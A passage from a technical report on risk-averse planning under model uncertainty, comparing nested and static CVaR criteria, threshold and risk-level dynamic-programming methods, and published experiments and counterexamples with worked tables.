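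Lin and colleagues repeated each experiment on 100 data sets. The table gives means with variances in brackets. Their main setting, CVaR at α = 0.6 in this report's convention, is only mildly cautious.

| Approach | Winnings, true rate 0.45 | Winnings, true rate 0.55 | Inventory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR at 0.6, exact | 8.82 (9.92) | 17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
| Nested CVaR at 0.6, approximate | 8.26 (11.42) | 17.16 (6.50) | 83.55 (12.82) |
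| Best-fitting model only | 6.30 (26.46) | 17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| Nested worst case | 2.38 (7.02) | 4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Distributionally robust | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.77 (0) |

The distributionally robust planner plans for the worst distribution in a fixed set and never bets. A gambler who knew the true rate would stake 5 every time and expect to win 10.5 if the rate were 0.45 and 19.5 if it were 0.55. The mildly cautious nested agent gets most of those winnings, and its results vary much less than those of the planner that relies only on the best-fitting model.

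At a win rate of 0.45, the best-fitting model led its planner not to bet in 40 of the 100 data sets. Betting the maximum in the other 60 gives exactly the mean of 6.30 and the variance of 26.46 in the table. The variances therefore measure how much a policy's expected result depends on its initial data, and exclude the randomness of the bets themselves. Ten results drawn at a rate of 0.45 should mislead the planner in this way only about 27% of the time, so the sample contained more misleading data sets than expected, and the planner's disadvantage is probably smaller than the table suggests.

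With 100 past results instead of ten, the two approaches perform almost equally. The nested agent wins 9.26 at the lower rate and the other planner 9.45.

The worst-case row is harder to explain. Wins and losses are both possible at all six win rates, so no evidence can rule out the rate of 0.1, at which each unit staked loses 0.7 on average. A gambler who maximised the true worst case would therefore never bet, whether or not the criterion was nested. Numerical approximation is a more likely source of the difference from the distributionally robust planner than nesting, which is the explanation Lin and colleagues give. They stored posteriors on a grid with steps of 0.1, which can round a small probability down to zero.

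None of these comparisons isolates the effect of nesting. The planner with the best-fitting model neither learns during the six rounds nor guards against error, and Lin and colleagues did not test a static CVaR agent that updates its beliefs. Learning is also unusually easy in both problems, because the agent sees ξ whatever it does. A gambler who sits out a round still sees who won, so a cautious agent still gets the evidence it needs to stop being cautious.

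### Hidden rewards and chance within a model

In the Bayesian risk MDP, the agent can work out each reward from what it observes. Bielecki, Cialenco and Ruszczyński (2023), in *Risk filtering and risk-averse control of Markovian systems subject to model uncertainty*, drop this assumption and let costs depend directly on the unknown parameter. The agent can therefore know its state and action without knowing the resulting cost. They apply the theory to clinical trials and to an investor who is unsure of their own risk aversion.

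They evaluate present and future costs with a "risk filter", a function of the costs and the agent's current probabilities. It must be monotone, rise by a constant when every outcome rises by that constant, and ignore outcomes with zero probability. The last requirement settles the earlier dispute over excluded models by assumption, since returns under C and D cannot matter once the evidence has ruled those models out. They then derive a Bellman equation on belief states by adding a consistency condition across dates and assuming finite sets of states, actions and parameters.

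Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, generalise in another direction. Where the Bayesian risk MDP takes a plain average over chance within each model, they allow a second risk measure:

outer risk over the posterior of { inner risk over chance within each model }

The nested criterion is the Bayesian risk MDP when the inner layer is an expectation, and the Bayes-adaptive MDP when both layers are. Ma and colleagues show, under continuity conditions, that the optimal value and policy converge to those for the true model as the posterior concentrates. Only the outer layer's risk aversion fades as this happens. If both layers use CVaR at α, the criterion can average over only the worst α² of outcomes in a single step, which is 4% for α = 0.2.

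### The timing of evidence

Suppose the agent holds a position that returns 0, 50, 100 or 100 under the four equally likely models A to D, and has no choices left. The position's static CVaR at 0.5 is 25 regardless of what the agent may learn before the payoff, but its nested value depends on that information.

| What the agent learns before the payoff | Score after each possible signal | Nested value |
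|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 25 |
| Whether the model is in {A, B} or {C, D} | 0 or 100 | 0 |
| Whether the model is in {A, B, C} or is D | 16.7 or 100 | 16.7 |
| Whether the model is A or in {B, C, D} | 0 or 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Which model is true | 0, 50, 100 or 100 | 25 |

In the second row, the agent applies CVaR after bad news and counts only A, the worse of the two models left, so it ignores the 50 under B. It also applies CVaR before the signal. The worst half of the distribution at that point is the bad-news case, which has a value of 0, so the agent ignores the 100s under C and D.

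No decision depends on the signal, but expecting it can change the nested agent's earlier decisions. If someone offers the nested agent a sure 10 for its position before the signal arrives, it accepts, because it values the position at 0. A sophisticated agent with a static criterion has no later choices to foresee, so it values the position at 25 and refuses. The nested agent would pay up to 25 to stop the signal from arriving. It would also pay up to 8.3 to learn whether A is true, although it could not act on the answer.

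The return has the same distribution in every row, but the nested value differs, so it is not law-invariant. Benyamine and colleagues' theorem that almost no cautious law-invariant criterion has a Bellman equation on physical states therefore does not apply to it. The table also shows why Rojas and Lee call nested measures typically hard to interpret. The static CVaR of 25 is the average return over the worst half of the models, whereas the nested value of 33.3 is not the average over any fixed fraction that someone could have chosen in advance without knowing the order of the evidence.

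The nested value is defensible when interim positions matter in themselves. A firm that must report a risk-adjusted value after the signal will report 0 if the news is bad. Someone who cares only about the final return has no comparable reason to mark the position down beforehand.

### Compounding over many steps

CVaR at level α is the lowest expected return obtainable by reweighting outcome probabilities by factors of at most 1/α. A nested criterion allows this reweighting at every step, so over T steps the factors can multiply up to 1/α^T. The nested value can be as low as the CVaR of the total return at level α^T, but no lower. At α = 0.05, this lower bound is the average of the worst 1 in 400 outcomes for two steps and the worst 1 in 8,000 for three.

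The four-model example reaches this limit. Applying the criterion twice at level 0.5 gives a combined level of 0.25, which is the probability of model A alone, and the value is A's return of 0.

The effect can be severe over more steps. In a longer example, an agent considers 1,024 equally likely models, one of which returns 0 while the rest return 100. The agent receives nine signals in turn and learns from each which half of the remaining models contains the true one. Two models remain after the ninth signal, and if one of them is the bad model, CVaR at 0.5 is 0. One signal earlier, an agent that has not ruled out the bad model has an even chance of reaching that pair, so CVaR at 0.5 is again 0. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the nested value at the start is 0, whereas the static CVaR at 0.5 is 99.8.

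The risk level of a nested criterion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step. An agent that applies α = 0.05 every day can be far more cautious than one that applies it once a month to the same prospects. The planner could choose a milder level for each step, such as 0.74 over ten steps, which makes the agent at most as cautious as if it considered only about the worst 5% of outcomes. But if nearly all the uncertainty is resolved in a single step, the agent behaves as if its overall level were 0.74.

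In the Bayesian risk MDP, learning limits the compounding of risk aversion because the risk measure applies only to uncertainty about the model. Once the agent knows the model, CVaR acts on a single number and returns it unchanged. If an agent instead applies nested CVaR to chance outcomes, the compounding continues even after it knows the model.

### How the penalty shrinks with data

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how fast the caution fades. They use a simplified Bayesian risk MDP in which the agent keeps its posterior fixed while it plans, as though a new model were drawn from that posterior at every step. They compare a given policy's value in this MDP with its value under the true model. Their result assumes known rewards, a separate Dirichlet posterior for the transitions from each state and action, and enough visits to every state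 that the policy uses.

With a large amount of data, the average penalty that the agent applies at state s is about

γ · k(α) · σ_s / √N_s

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true model, and N_s is the number of transitions observed from that state under the policy's action. The factor k(α) is the standard normal density at its α-quantile, divided by α. It is about 0.80 at α = 0.5, 2.06 at α = 0.05 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. Since σ_s/√N_s is the standard error of the estimated next-step value, an agent with α = 0.05 subtracts about two standard errors at each step.

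The agent needs four times as much data to halve the penalty. The penalty shrinks much more slowly than in the examples with a few distinct models, where each additional signal that agrees with the earlier ones divides the remaining doubt by a constant factor. Under a Dirichlet posterior, there are always models close to the true one that the data cannot yet exclude.

The penalties also add up over the horizon. Suppose σ_s is 10 and N_s is 100 at every state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. The penalty is then about 1.9 per step, and the discounted total is ten times that, or about 19. With γ = 0.99, the total would be about 204. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of plentiful data, but they show that a long horizon can cancel out the benefit of many observations.

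Wang and Zhou turn this into a learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the agent draws models from its posterior, solves the nested problem with those draws, follows the resulting policy, and then updates its posterior. The number of draws controls how much the agent explores, since a small random sample sometimes makes a poorly understood action look good. Wang and Zhou use about 1/α draws in their analysis of contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the agent sees some information before picking an option. With α = 0.05, the agent draws 20 values for each option and picks the option whose lowest draw is highest. With α = 1, it uses a single draw, which is the standard method of Thompson sampling.

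Regret here is the CVaR the agent gives up, under its current posterior, by not choosing the best option. Total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T · ln T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The bound is roughly proportional to 1/α, so it rises as α shrinks and the agent becomes more cautious.

This procedure is time consistent only within an episode. The agent plans with a fixed posterior and does not account for what it will learn, so it may adopt a different policy when it solves the problem again with new data. The full Bayesian risk MDP avoids this by including the updated posterior in the Bellman equation, but it requires much more computation.

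### Nested and static values compared

Unlike in the examples of compounding, a nested criterion can be as cautious as the static one or less cautious, as two rows of the earlier table show. With no signal, the nested value equals the static value of 25, and with a signal that singles out model A, it is higher, at 33.3. The two values can also differ when the bad returns are identical.

Suppose three models have prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and returns of −10, 0 and −10. Before the payoff, the agent learns whether the third model is true. With α = 0.2, the static CVaR is −10, because the two bad models make up exactly the worst fifth of outcomes.

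The nested calculation starts with the values after the signal. If the third model is true, the value is −10. Otherwise, the first model has a posterior probability of 1/9 and fills five-ninths of the worst fifth, so the value is about −5.56. Before the signal, the worst fifth consists of the third model, with probability 0.1, and another 0.1 of probability from the other case. The nested value is therefore the average of −10 and −5.56, which is −7.78.

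The decomposition of static CVaR explains the difference. To reproduce the static value, the agent would have to use a level of 1 if the third model is true and about 0.11 if it is not, but the nested agent uses 0.2 in both cases. In the first case the level makes no difference, because only one model is left. In the second, the nested agent is less risk-averse than the static criterion requires. In Pflug and Pichler's example, the nested scores are also higher than the static ones, at 54.25 against 51 for X and 53.25 against 53 for Y.

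Lin and colleagues present an inequality that seems to imply a fixed order between the nested and static values. In terms of rewards, their first step replaces the later CVaR with the average over the posterior, which cannot lower the value. Their second step equates the result with the static criterion, which is invalid if that criterion is CVaR over models.

CVaR over models keeps each model fixed throughout, but the expression in the inequality uses that model only for the first step and then uses the posterior prediction, which averages over the models still possible. In the three-model example, the first model's own return is −10, but the expression assigns it −1.11, the average return of the first two models after the signal has excluded the third. The whole expression comes to −5.56.

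| Criterion at α = 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Static CVaR over models | −10 |
| Nested CVaR | −7.78 |
| CVaR for the first step, posterior average afterwards | −5.56 |

The inequality correctly places the nested value below −5.56, so being cautious at later steps as well gives a lower score than being cautious only at the first step. It doesn't compare the nested value with the static value of −10.

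Lin and colleagues also conclude that the static criterion always gives a higher expected cost than the nested one, and call this a benefit of nesting. Their own inequality, stated in costs, gives the opposite order. Even a correct ordering would not show that either criterion leads to better decisions, because it compares two scores for the same plan, and the choice of score does not change how the plan performs.

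For any fixed plan over T steps, the nested value and the static CVaR over models at level α both lie between the CVaR of the total return at level α^T and the expected return. Either the nested value or the static CVaR can be the larger.

### Effects on realised returns

When an agent must give something up to get evidence, a nested criterion also affects how much it chooses to learn. Sengupta (2026) tested this in *Depth or Description?* with a planner that can make this trade before it acts. The planner scores uncertain returns by a blend of the mean, with weight 1 − μ, and CVaR, with weight μ. By default, it applies the blend only to the final action and averages over the answers it might receive beforehand. In the nested version, it applies the blend to the answers as well. Unlike the Bayesian risk MDP, this version does not first average over chance within each model.

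In Sengupta's worked example, the world is safe with probability 0.9 and risky otherwise. Acting gives a reward of 1 in the safe case and −1 in the risky one, and waiting gives 0. The agent can first run a probe, at a penalty of 0.02, that returns "calm" with probability 0.9 in the safe case and 0.5 in the risky one. The blend gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.2. Acting without the probe scores 0.40. After a calm reading, acting scores 0.651, and after an alarm the agent waits and scores 0.

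A calm reading has probability 0.86, so under the default method the probe is worth 0.86 · 0.651 − 0.02, or 0.54, and the agent probes. The nested method penalises the spread between 0.651 and 0, which lowers the probe's value to 0.358, so the agent acts at once. Applying the blend once, to the episode's final return, gives 0.40 for acting at once and 0.26 for probing, so in this example the static method also favours acting at once.

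To measure the effect on actual outcomes, Sengupta generated 300 random problems with a rare bad state. The options in each were to wait, to hedge, to use any of two or three costly sensors, or to take a bold action that lost 2, 4 or 8 in the bad state. One of the sensors could detect that state. He fixed the protocol before he saw any results.

| Weight on CVaR, μ | Level α | Effect of nesting on realised returns |
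|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | CVaR falls by about 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No detectable change in CVaR |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | CVaR rises by 0.024 looking one step ahead and 0.040 looking two steps ahead, while the mean falls by 0.027 and 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.05 | The agent always waits |

At μ = 0.25, nesting also raised by a third the chance of a loss at least half as large as the maximum possible. An informative sensor creates a spread between good and bad readings, and the nested criterion counts that spread as risk. A mildly cautious agent therefore bought less information and then took the bold action without protection.

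At μ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, nesting improved the tail but lowered the mean by almost the same amount. The planner was meant to maximise an equal blend of the two, which barely changed (about −0.0015 with one step of lookahead and +0.0015 with two).

The default method is also recursive and time consistent, so the experiment shows the effect of adding caution at the information-gathering steps and does not compare nested with static planning. It still shows that an agent can follow a cautious, time-consistent criterion exactly and get worse realised returns in the tail.

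## Carrying a threshold or a risk level in the state

A committed agent keeps following its original plan even when optimizing its criterion again would give a different one, so it must remember something about the original problem. Storing the whole plan can take an enormous amount of memory because its actions may depend on the full history. If the criterion is the CVaR of the total return, the agent needs to remember only one extra number. Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011 that this number be a threshold for the total reward. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed in 2015 that it be a risk level instead. The threshold method finds the best plan, but the risk-level method, which many later papers adopted, sometimes does not.

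### The threshold method

The method starts from the threshold form of CVaR. If Z is the total return and z the threshold, the best CVaR that any plan π can reach is

max over z of { z − (1/α) · min over π of E[max(z − Z, 0)] }

The agent maximises over plans and the CVaR formula maximises over thresholds, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. The agent can fix a threshold z, find the plan with the smallest expected shortfall below z, and then compare the results across thresholds.

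To find that plan, the agent must keep track of how much of the threshold it has yet to earn. Let U(s, b, z) be the smallest expected shortfall from physical state s with posterior b when an amount z remains. For undiscounted rewards,

U(s, b, z) = min over a of Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, b′, z − R(s, a))

After the last step, U is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ, the remaining threshold becomes (z − R(s, a))/γ, and the right-hand side is multiplied by γ.

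Ni and Lai (2026) use this method in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* for an agent that learns its rewards from people's comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. They simplify the search by noting that the best threshold lies within any known bounds on the total return, and that the agent gains nothing by randomising, because for a fixed threshold the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities.

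In the four-model example, an agent that gets bad news chooses between a safe 20 and a gamble that returns 0 or 50. The table shows the expected shortfall of each choice after bad news, and the score of the best plan for each threshold at α = 0.5.

| Threshold z | Shortfall of the gamble | Shortfall of the safe action | Better choice | Score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | Safe | 20 |
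| 30 | 15 | 10 | Safe | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Either | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | Gamble | 25 |
| 100 | 75 | 80 | Gamble | 25 |
| 110 | 85 | 90 | Gamble | 15 |

The best score is 25, the CVaR of the plan to gamble. The score stays flat at 20 for thresholds between 20 and 40 before it rises, so a search that only follows the slope could stop too early. The score of a fixed plan never levels off below its maximum, but here the best plan changes with the threshold.

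Suppose the agent starts with z = 50. After bad news it compares shortfalls of 25 and 30 and gambles, as it planned. Once z is fixed, the agent no longer uses α. It minimises an expectation, and an agent that does this keeps its plan when evidence arrives.

But the agent must keep z. If it chose a new threshold after bad news, with α still at 0.5, it would be re-planning and would abandon the gamble.

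The threshold also carries the information the agent needs about models it has ruled out. If C and D return 10 instead of 100, the best thresholds lie between 10 and 20, and the agent chooses the safe action after bad news, even though its belief state is the same as when they return 100.

Any threshold z from 50 to 100 is optimal in the original version, but 100 is the better choice because it penalizes waste after good news. With z = 50, the agent can waste 40 of the 100 it earns there without incurring a shortfall.

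### The traveller and the investor

In Osogami and Morimura's traffic example, a traveller who re-plans with CVaR at 0.2 takes the detour from B′ through B regardless of traffic, which is a sure loss. The threshold method prevents this loss.

With travel times instead of rewards, the traveller minimises the expected excess over a threshold. A threshold of 66 minutes is optimal. The traveller reaches B′ after 10 minutes, with 56 left. In busy traffic, the direct road takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise, so its expected excess is 0.8 · 14 + 0.2 · 94 = 30 minutes. The detour always takes 115 minutes, an excess of 59, so the traveller stays on the direct road. In normal traffic, the detour takes 55 minutes, which is within the 56 left, while the direct road takes 60. The traveller therefore uses the detour only when it is quicker.

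A blend of the mean and CVaR needs only a small change, provided that it applies to the total return. For a fixed z, the agent maximises

E[(1 − λ) · Z − (λ/α) · max(z − Z, 0)]

The investor in Rudloff and colleagues' example gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.05, and plans to bet again after a gain but move to the safe asset after a loss. A threshold of 0.75 keeps the investor to this plan. After a gain, the investor has 1.5 and cannot end below 0.75 with either the safe asset or a second bet, so only the mean matters and the investor bets. After a loss, the investor has exactly 0.75, and a second bet could halve it. The penalty on that shortfall has a weight of 10, so the investor moves to the safe asset.

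### Distributions instead of single values

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version of the method. It adds a variable called a stock, which tracks the rewards received so far. For each combination of state and stock, the method computes the whole distribution of the future return, not just its mean or expected shortfall.

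To apply this to CVaR, the planner starts the stock at −z, so that it always equals minus the remaining threshold. At each step, the planner keeps the action whose distribution has the smallest expected shortfall below that threshold. Comparing actions step by step works because the expected shortfall beforehand is the probability-weighted average of the expected shortfalls after each possible next state. If one continuation has a smaller expected shortfall after every next state, it also has a smaller one beforehand. CVaR lacks this property, so the planner still needs the stock and has to choose the starting threshold. The same procedure can serve other goals, such as keeping the total reward close to a target.

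The main drawback of both versions is the size of the enlarged state space. The reward so far can take any value in a range that grows with the horizon, and Hau and colleagues report that researchers have therefore considered the approach inefficient. How much this matters depends on the problem. For example, if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and 10, the total over 20 steps takes at most 201 values.

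### The risk level as a budget

A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can cover its range with the same grid in every problem. This is the main attraction of the method that Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed. In it, an imagined adversary changes the transition probabilities to hurt the agent, and the current risk level y records how much more it may do. As Rigter and colleagues restate it for a known MDP, the Bellman equation is

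V(s, y) = max over a of { R(s, a) + min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) }

The risk level y starts at α. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. When the process moves to s′, the level becomes y · ξ(s′), so the factors along any history multiply to at most 1/α, the limit in the definition of CVaR.

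At a level of 1, the adversary has used up its budget on this history, and the agent is risk-neutral from then on. If the agent reaches a state that the adversary made less likely, the level falls and the agent becomes more cautious. For a fixed plan, this is the decomposition of CVaR over evidence, applied at every step.

The recursion gives the correct values for the two versions of the four-model example, 25 and 10. If C and D return 100, the level after bad news is 1, and the agent gambles. If they return 10, the adversary puts all the weight on good news, the level after bad news is 0, and the agent plays safe.

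### Planning with an unknown model

Rigter and colleagues extended the equation to agents that are still learning the model. They replace P with P_b, the transition probability averaged over the posterior, and add the history to the state so the agent can compute its posterior. They then treat planning as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the adversary chooses the factors ξ.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the RA-BAMCP algorithm searches only part of the game. It simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the moves that look best for whichever player is choosing. The adversary has a continuous range of moves, so the algorithm picks new ones to try by fitting a statistical model to the results of earlier moves and looking for those that might hurt the agent most.

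They tested it on two problems. In the first, a gambler starts with 10 units and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 of them in each of six rounds, winning or losing the stake. The gambler does not know the win rate. Its prior mean is 10/11, but most of the prior weight is on rates close to 0 or 1. In the second, a car crosses a road network to reach a destination, with a reward of 80 for arriving and a penalty for each unit of travel time. The travel times on highways, main roads, streets and lanes are unknown.

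For each planner, the simulation drew 2,000 true models from the prior and ran one episode on each model. The table gives the CVaR of the realised returns. Each cautious planner optimised for the risk level at the head of the column.

| Planner | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Risk-level equation on belief states | 10.00 | 20.77 | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |
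| Risk-level equation on the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Expected return only | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

At α = 0.03, the sensible gambler hardly bets and keeps the initial 10 units. The planner that used only the average model lost everything in its worst 3% of episodes. With a known win rate of 10/11, a gambler loses the first two rounds only 0.8% of the time. Under the actual prior, this happens 5% of the time, because a first loss makes a true rate close to 0 more likely. A planner that ignores uncertainty about the model treats the rounds as independent, so it underestimates the chance of repeated losses.

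At α = 0.2, the four cautious planners in the betting game differ by little more than one standard error. RA-BAMCP clearly outperforms all its rivals only in driving at α = 0.2. In driving at α = 0.03, the policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy in small steps, scored slightly higher than RA-BAMCP. It did badly in betting at the same level, and Rigter and colleagues attribute its uneven results to local optima.

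Risk aversion lowered the average return in the driving problem, from 50.2 for the planner that maximised expected return to 38.3 for RA-BAMCP at α = 0.2 and 29.6 at α = 0.03. In the betting game, RA-BAMCP took 18 to 79 seconds per episode, while solving the risk-level equation on belief states took well over two hours.

### Exchanging a maximum and a minimum

Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the risk-level equation can give the wrong answer however finely the planner divides the range of levels. The static problem is

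max over plans of { min over the adversary's choices of expected return }

The agent commits to a plan, and the adversary then reweights the outcomes of that plan. The Bellman equation reverses this order, so the adversary first chooses a level for each next state and the agent then chooses the best action for that level. Moving second is an advantage, so the equation may overstate what the agent can achieve but never understates it.

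The counterexample has a single decision and α = 0.5. Two states are equally likely. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it earns 10.

The plan to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, because the first state makes up the worst half of the distribution. The plan to gamble returns −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half averages (0.2 · (−50) + 0.3 · 10)/0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

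The risk-level equation gives 4. Let ζ be the weight the adversary puts on the first state. In this example, ζ is also the risk level in that state.

| Plan | Expected return after the adversary's choice | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 10 − 10ζ | 0, at ζ = 1 |
| Gamble | The larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 | −14, at ζ = 0.4 |
| Better of the two for each ζ | 10 − 10ζ up to ζ = 0.6, then 90ζ − 50 | 4, at ζ = 0.6 |

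The last row describes an agent that takes the certain 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and gambles when ζ is above it. No real agent can do this, because the adversary is only a way to represent the CVaR calculation and the agent does not observe ζ when it reaches the first state. Tossing a coin between the two actions does not help either. Hau and colleagues point out that a randomised plan never has a higher CVaR than the best deterministic plan.

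The overestimate can also lead to a bad decision. In the four-model example, let C and D return 40, and add a hedge that returns 5 under A and 40 under B.

| Choice after bad news | A | B | C | D | CVaR at 0.5 before the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Safe | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Hedge | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 22.5 |

The hedge is the best plan, but the risk-level equation never selects it. After bad news, the safe action beats the hedge at every level below 5/6, and the gamble beats it at every level above. At 5/6, the safe action and the gamble both score 20, and the hedge scores 19. The equation gives a value of about 23.3, but the plan it selects is worth only 20. The threshold method does select the hedge, because with z = 40 the expected shortfall after bad news is 17.5 for the hedge and 20 for each of the others.

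The true model is unknown in this example, so the example is also a counterexample to the Bayes-adaptive version of the equation. Hau and colleagues list Rigter and colleagues among those who extended the original result without proving it. The CVaRs in the results table remain valid because they come from realised returns. The claim that RA-BAMCP is close to optimal in the betting game now has less support, because the benchmark was another solution of the same equation.

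Hau and colleagues construct a problem in which the loss from the recommended action grows without limit as one of the rewards increases. Such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why the percentile escapes

The equation is exact if the plan is fixed in advance and its actions do not depend on the risk level, because there is then only a minimum to compute and no maximum to exchange with it. Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed for so long because the method correctly evaluates such plans.

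The percentile of the total return also has a correct equation for choosing plans. Its decomposition maximizes the guarantee over divisions of the permitted failure rate, and the agent can exchange this maximum with its own maximum over plans. The remaining minimum over signals does not interfere with choosing the best plan, because the agent chooses a separate action after each signal, and improving the guarantee after one never lowers it after another. An agent can therefore carry its permitted failure rate from step to step and follow the optimal plan.

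Hau and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of this equation by Li, Zhong and Brandeau. Li and colleagues claimed to optimise the lower of the two definitions of a quantile, but their equation computes the upper one.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) fares worse than CVaR. It is the highest value, over all β > 0, of

ERM_β(Z) − log(1/α)/β

where ERM_β is the entropic risk measure with risk aversion β. A risk-level equation that Ni and Lai had proposed for it in 2022 is wrong even for a fixed plan. Hau and colleagues give an example with a return of 1 or 0, equally likely, and α = 0.75. The proposed equation gives 1/3, but the true EVaR is about 0.14. They derive a correct formula for evaluating plans, which still fails for choosing them. The original definition offers a way around this, because β enters through a maximum, as the threshold does for CVaR. A planner can fix β, find the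 best plan under the entropic measure and then search over β.

### One policy for every risk level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that a planner using the risk-level method cannot, in general, solve the equation once and then act optimally from any starting α, whatever algorithm it uses. This had seemed to be a further advantage over the threshold method, which needs a separate search for each α.

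A second example from Hau and colleagues again has two equally likely states, and the agent has three actions in the first. The best action depends on the initial risk level.

| Initial level α | Best action in the first state | Risk level on reaching that state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Second | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Third | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | First | 0.5 |

In all three cases the agent arrives in the same state with the same risk level but needs a different action. A policy that looks only at the state and the current level can choose the right action in at most one case. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend solving the problem separately for each initial risk level of interest.

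The same example helps explain the overestimate. The risk-level equation produces a policy that takes the second action at levels up to 0.5 and the first action above that. For a starting level of α = 0.5, the equation gives a CVaR of 100, but the plan the agent carries out takes the second action and has a true CVaR of 0. The third action, which the equation never selects, would have given a CVaR of 50.

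If the agent takes the second action, the whole worst half of the distribution lies in the first state. The adversary should double that state's weight, which would raise the level there to 1. But at a level of 1 the policy would switch to the first action, which is best for an agent that is close to risk-neutral. In the equation, the adversary avoids triggering this switch by leaving the probabilities unchanged. The equation therefore overstates the agent's value by counting on a switch that the agent never makes.

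Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. For a given policy, the equation's value is correct only if some assignment of risk levels to every point of every history meets three requirements. The levels must reproduce the worst-case reweighting of complete histories, the adversary's changes must give valid probabilities at every step, and the policy must take the same actions at those levels as in the plan under evaluation. If no assignment meets all three, the equation overstates the policy's CVaR. The test is hard to use in practice because it requires the worst-case reweighting, and anyone who has that can compute the CVaR directly. It is still an open question whether every plan has a matching policy that passes the test for one chosen α.

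Another response is to keep the equation and change the criterion. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications for Robust MDPs* defines a risk measure, DCVaR, that the equation computes exactly. DCVaR is time consistent and has optimal policies that can be computed efficiently. It resembles a nested CVaR whose risk level adjusts to the agent's gains and losses.

An agent that adopts DCVaR gives up the plain meaning of static CVaR. In the counterexample with a single decision, DCVaR assigns a value of 4 to a problem in which no plan averages more than 0 over its worst half of outcomes, which would mislead someone who wants a guarantee about that half. An agent that mainly needs a rule it will keep following can use DCVaR to avoid the fixed risk level of nested CVaR.

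### When the reward so far is not enough

Under CVaR over models, remembering the reward so far does not give the agent enough information. For a fixed threshold z, it has to minimise

Σ b₀(P) · max(z − ρ(π, P), 0)

where b₀ is the prior and ρ(π, P) is the return of plan π under model P. That return is an average over all the histories that P could produce, including those that did not occur.

The noisy-signal example, in which the signal is right with probability 0.9, shows the difficulty. After a signal for the first model, the agent can again bet on that model, for 100 or nothing, or take a safe 60. The example now has two versions, which differ in what happens after the opposite signal. In one, the agent bets on the second model on the same terms. In the other, it has no choice and receives 400 if the first model is true and nothing otherwise.

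| After a signal for the second model | After a signal for the first model | Return under the first model | Return under the second model | Expected shortfall below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the second model | Bet | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Bet on the second model | Safe | 54 | 96 | 18 |
| 400 or nothing | Bet | 130 | 0 | 45 |
| 400 or nothing | Safe | 94 | 6 | 42 |

At α = 0.5, a threshold of 90 is optimal in both versions. An agent that has just seen a signal for the first model therefore has the same posterior, reward so far and threshold in each, but it should bet in the first version and play safe in the second. No rule based only on those three quantities can choose correctly in both, because the versions differ in what the agent would have earned after the other signal.

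An agent that used the threshold method here would optimise the CVaR of the total return instead. The method works in the four-model example only because the two criteria coincide there. The percentile over models and the soft-robust blend have the same problem, since they also depend on the return under each model.

The agent could record, for each model, how much the plan earns in the histories that can no longer occur. This adds one number per model to the state. The agent could instead leave the state as it is and change the probabilities by applying Bayes' rule to a reweighted prior.

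## Update rules that preserve the initial plan

Under CVaR over models, an agent can keep to its original plan by changing its prior. It first shifts probability towards the models on which the plan does worst. It then updates this reweighted prior by Bayes' rule and maximises ordinary expected return. The agent does not need to keep a threshold or risk level in its state, but it has to solve the whole original problem to find the prior, and its later choices can depend on outcomes that are no longer possible. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may choose this way.

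### Deriving the reweighted prior

In the reweighting form of CVaR, with ρ(π, i) for the return of plan π under model i, the agent solves

max over π of min over q of Σ q(i) · ρ(π, i), where 0 ≤ q(i) ≤ p(i)/α and the q(i) sum to one

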